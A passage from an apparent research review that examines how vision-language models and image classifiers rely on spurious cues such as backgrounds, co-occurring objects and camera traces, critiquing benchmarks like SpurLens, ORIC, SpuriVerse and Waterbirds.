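Reporting only the largest gap inflates the estimates. Suppose a model recognises an object in 96% of images whatever else they show, and its answers don't depend on the wording. With 50 images at each end of the ranking and 20 unrelated cues, the largest gap would still average about 7 points by chance. Qwen2-VL's average gaps on the two ImageNet datasets were slightly smaller than this, at 5.9 and 6.7 points. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, with 100 images at each end and 78% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 11 points, well below the measured 20.

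Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and reported that the signals are statistically significant. This is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is, especially when the gaps are small. Choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half would remove the inflation.

The effect depends strongly on the object, so a model's average gap is a poor guide to any particular one. Without the cue, average recognition falls and the differences between classes grow, because some objects are barely affected while others become much harder to recognise. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants seven times as often in streets without one as in random images. For LLaVA, the most influential cue for birds was a feeder, which Neuhaus and colleagues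 also found to be a cue for hummingbirds in ordinary classifiers.

SpurLens compares different photographs, so a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. To test the cue more directly, Hosseini and colleagues removed the image patches containing the object and asked the models whether it was present. On COCO, the three models they tested still answered "yes" for 35% to 40% of images with the cue and 15% to 16% of those without it. Images with missing patches are unfamiliar input, which probably raised both figures, and the shape of the gap may have revealed the object. The Qwen and Llama models also reported objects in 4% to 6% of completely black images, so some false answers do not depend on visual cues.

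Changing the instructions mostly changed how readily the models answered "yes". Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its recognition without the cue from 85.2% to 91.2%, but also raised its hallucination rate with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the picture first lowered hallucination to 5.6% and recognition to 72.0%. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt didn't solve the problem either.

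Part of the bias may already be in the image encoder. Simple classifiers trained on its features had an average recognition gap of about 6 points on Hard ImageNet, similar to Qwen2-VL's. However, these classifiers were trained on Hard ImageNet photographs, where objects usually appear with their cues, so they could have learned to associate the two there. Changing the mix of training data changed the size of the gap, but nearly all classes still had one.

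### Unexpected objects and missing ones

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models different questions about the same photographs. The first 50 questions had answers that fitted the scene, such as whether a baseball field contained a bat. The new questions asked about an unexpected object that was present, such as a large vehicle on the same field, or a plausible one that was absent, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. The models were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over yes and no answers. Janus-Pro-7B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions but between 58 and 61 on the new ones, where guessing would give about 50.

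The researchers conclude that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the images were identical, but the objects in question differed. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat, and a cow looks rather like a sheep in any setting. The full benchmark has a similar problem, since its 2,000 questions are about objects that cover less of the picture than the typical object in it.

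On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6, so the 50 questions exaggerate how badly these models do in general. The published scores imply that both models missed unexpected objects more often than they reported expected objects that were absent. The rates were about 29% and 13% for GPT-5, and about 25% and 15% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's mistakes instead of suspected cues. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

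That filter is fairly weak. If a model is right half the time with or without the cue, a drop of at least three answers out of ten occurs by chance 13% of the time. With three independent models, a harmless cue would pass about a third of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect.

All 15 models did worse than random guessing (40.7%) on the 124 original questions. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because the researchers chose the questions from those it had answered incorrectly. The other models' results are more informative, although questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. On the generated pictures with the cue, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. A better comparison would be its accuracy on the matching pictures without the cue, which have the same questions and the same kind of image.

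Warnings helped more here than in SpurLens. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then ignore them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still close to guessing. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures raised accuracy on cues it had not trained on from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%, possibly because the model learned to avoid the obvious answer even when it was right.

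Not every hallucinated object comes from context. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) hid the parts of the picture that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to most when it named an absent object. If the object disappeared from the answer, the study attributed the hallucination to something unclear in the picture. If it remained, the study attributed it to the model's priors. Across 500 images, hallucinations attributed to unclear details were about twice as common as those attributed to priors. The two causes can overlap, since a model may read a blurred white spot as a ball only because the spot is on a baseball field.

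*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) separates these causes by using questions about objects in the picture, absent objects unrelated to the scene, and absent objects that would fit, such as a chair beside a table. If a model wrongly answers "yes" more often for the chair than for an unrelated object, the difference estimates the effect of co-occurrence. The benchmark also includes questions about the colour of the absent chair, which test whether the model accepts the false assumption that the chair is there.

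*ReactBench* (2026) is closer to a controlled experiment, because it removes an object from a photograph and tests whether the model still reports it. It then uses a language model to decide what prompted each error: something still visible that the removed object is normally part of or attached to, an activity that usually involves the object, or the scene. But the instructions to that language model already state that co-occurrence caused the error, so the resulting categories can't test whether it did. Traces left by the editing could also cause the tested model to report the removed object.

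The newest closed model in these comparisons is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the newest open model is Qwen3.5-9B. Later models may have improved or may fail on different cues.

### Measuring which patches matter

When a model's internal computations are accessible, an experimenter can measure which parts of an image it uses. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that represents a picture as 196 patches, called tokens. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the true class fell. They call this fall the token's influence, and they compare tokens inside and outside the box that ImageNet's annotators drew around the object:

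A-TSI = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside
M-TSI = largest influence outside the box ÷ largest influence inside

A token spuriosity index (TSI) above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. If removing a watermark patch lowers the probability by 0.06 and removing the most important object patch lowers it by 0.03, the M-TSI is 2. The A-TSI could still be low, because most other patches outside the object may have no influence.

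Kang and colleagues compared three versions of the same architecture. One learned from labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, learned without them. DINO learned by matching different views of the same image, and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table shows the average index for the 26,317 images that all three versions classified correctly and for the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

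| Training method | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On the images that all three models classified correctly, DINO relied much less on the surroundings than the other two. MAE relied on them most, although it also learned without labels, so the absence of labels can't explain DINO's result. The comparison shows that the training method matters when the architecture is fixed, but testing whether it matters more than architecture would require training several architectures in the same way.

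Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious features in the images they classify correctly, but the evidence is mixed. A-TSI was higher on the correctly classified images for two of the three models. M-TSI was higher on the misclassified images overall, but mainly because of small objects. For the largest objects in the study, the supervised model's M-TSI was 0.51 on the correctly classified images and 0.39 on the misclassified ones.

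Differences between classes were again large. Space bars, hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had the three highest M-TSI values for every model on the correct images, ranging from 2.6 to 5.0. Space bars and hockey pucks are also in Hard ImageNet.

M-TSI measures reliance on anything outside the box, which isn't always spurious. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, for example, the box covers only a few of the plants. Removing single patches can also underestimate reliance on a uniform background, because the remaining patches of grass or water still provide the same cue. M-TSI is therefore better suited to finding watermarks and other small objects than the broad contexts in NICO++.

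### Camera traces as an invisible cue

An image's pixels can also contain cues that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) studied traces left by image processing, such as JPEG compression and resizing, and by the camera model and settings such as aperture and exposure time. These traces can indicate the subject because people photograph different things in different ways. In a public web collection, images with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than images of plots of land.

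To test whether such links cause shortcuts, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of images compressed with their class's setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The stronger the link, the more the network's features revealed the compression settings and the more those settings interfered with recognising the object. Only strong links noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary test images.

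The researchers repeated the test with camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images and CLIP's training method. Training on the set with the strongest links between topic and camera settings consistently produced the most interference. Because they controlled the correlation, this is good evidence that such correlations cause the sensitivity, but it doesn't establish how many errors they cause in ordinary use. The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network trained on the original images was only mildly sensitive.

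Among the pretrained encoders that Stojnić and colleagues tested, CLIP-style models and a supervised ConvNeXt were the most sensitive, and DINOv2 was less so. The researchers suggest that the DINO models are less sensitive because they aren't trained to predict an image's subject. DINOv2's training also blurs images and alters their colours, and this combination greatly reduced sensitivity in a ResNet-50.

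Reducing sensitivity to compression also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera model. On UrbanCars, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another. A likely reason is that compression, resizing and camera model all affect the same kind of fine pixel detail, whereas a background and a second object are separate cues that a model can substitute for each other.

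This complicates tests on web photographs, including NICO++. If photographers usually use long lenses for birds in water, a classifier might respond to the lens as well as the water. Swapping backgrounds wouldn't separate the two effects, because pasting also alters the pixels. An experimenter can resize and compress all test images identically, although traces of the original camera may remain.

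### Whether newer encoders ignore the Waterbirds background

An appendix to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (June 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues wanted to use Waterbirds to test whether they could remove a spurious correlation from image features. They report that the models they used, the base versions of ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, is trained on images and text), "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place".

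This was a side observation in a study of how to compare the concepts that different models represent. The intended measure was

(accuracy after removal − accuracy with biased training) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy with biased training)

If biased training barely lowers accuracy, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise. For example, if accuracy is 92.0% after biased training and 92.4% after balanced training, a change of 0.4 points would move the score from 0 to 1. Dhimoila and colleagues therefore dropped the measure. They offer no explanation and don't give the accuracies behind the remark.

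Average accuracy could also hide a moderate failure, because only about one in nine Waterbirds test images shows a waterbird on land. The remark is still plausible, because these encoders may represent birds so clearly that a simple classifier gains little from using the background. Hosseini and colleagues similarly say that Waterbirds isn't challenging for multimodal models that weren't trained on it.

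Older results for CLIP were worse. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not one of the three encoders in the June 2026 study, so the results don't contradict each other.

Natural photographs are a harder test than birds pasted onto backgrounds, but they have confounds of their own. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in CLIP's accuracy on the uncommon settings and attributes it partly to the background. But when *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures, the gap remained for some CLIP models, so the animals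 in uncommon settings must have been harder to recognise for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that backgrounds caused only a small fraction of the errors of one CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on CounterAnimal.

CLIP may also be less vulnerable to spurious cues than the classifiers it is often compared with. *From What to How* tested it on known spurious cues in ImageNet, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues, and found it more robust than linear classifiers. Larger versions of CLIP did better. CLIP was much weaker when a label was ambiguous or the image contained misleading text, so a test limited to backgrounds would miss some of its main failures.

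To test the June remark properly, researchers would train the same simple classifier on frozen features from each encoder, once with a biased set and once with a balanced set of the same size. They would report results for all four Waterbirds groups over repeated runs, and include an older encoder known to fail to confirm that the test can detect a shortcut. They would also vary the correlation strength, since an encoder that resists a 95% bias may still fail when the correlation is perfect.

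*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* has a suitable design for natural photographs. It takes pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, trains on images where each animal appears in only one setting, and includes the reversed pairings in the test set. Since the background and the animal predict the label equally well in training, a low score on the reversed images could mean that the classifier relies on the background, even if the features represent the animal well. Training the same classifier on both animals in both settings would show whether the encoder can tell them apart, and repeating the test on grey backgrounds would show how much of any remaining gap comes from the animals themselves.
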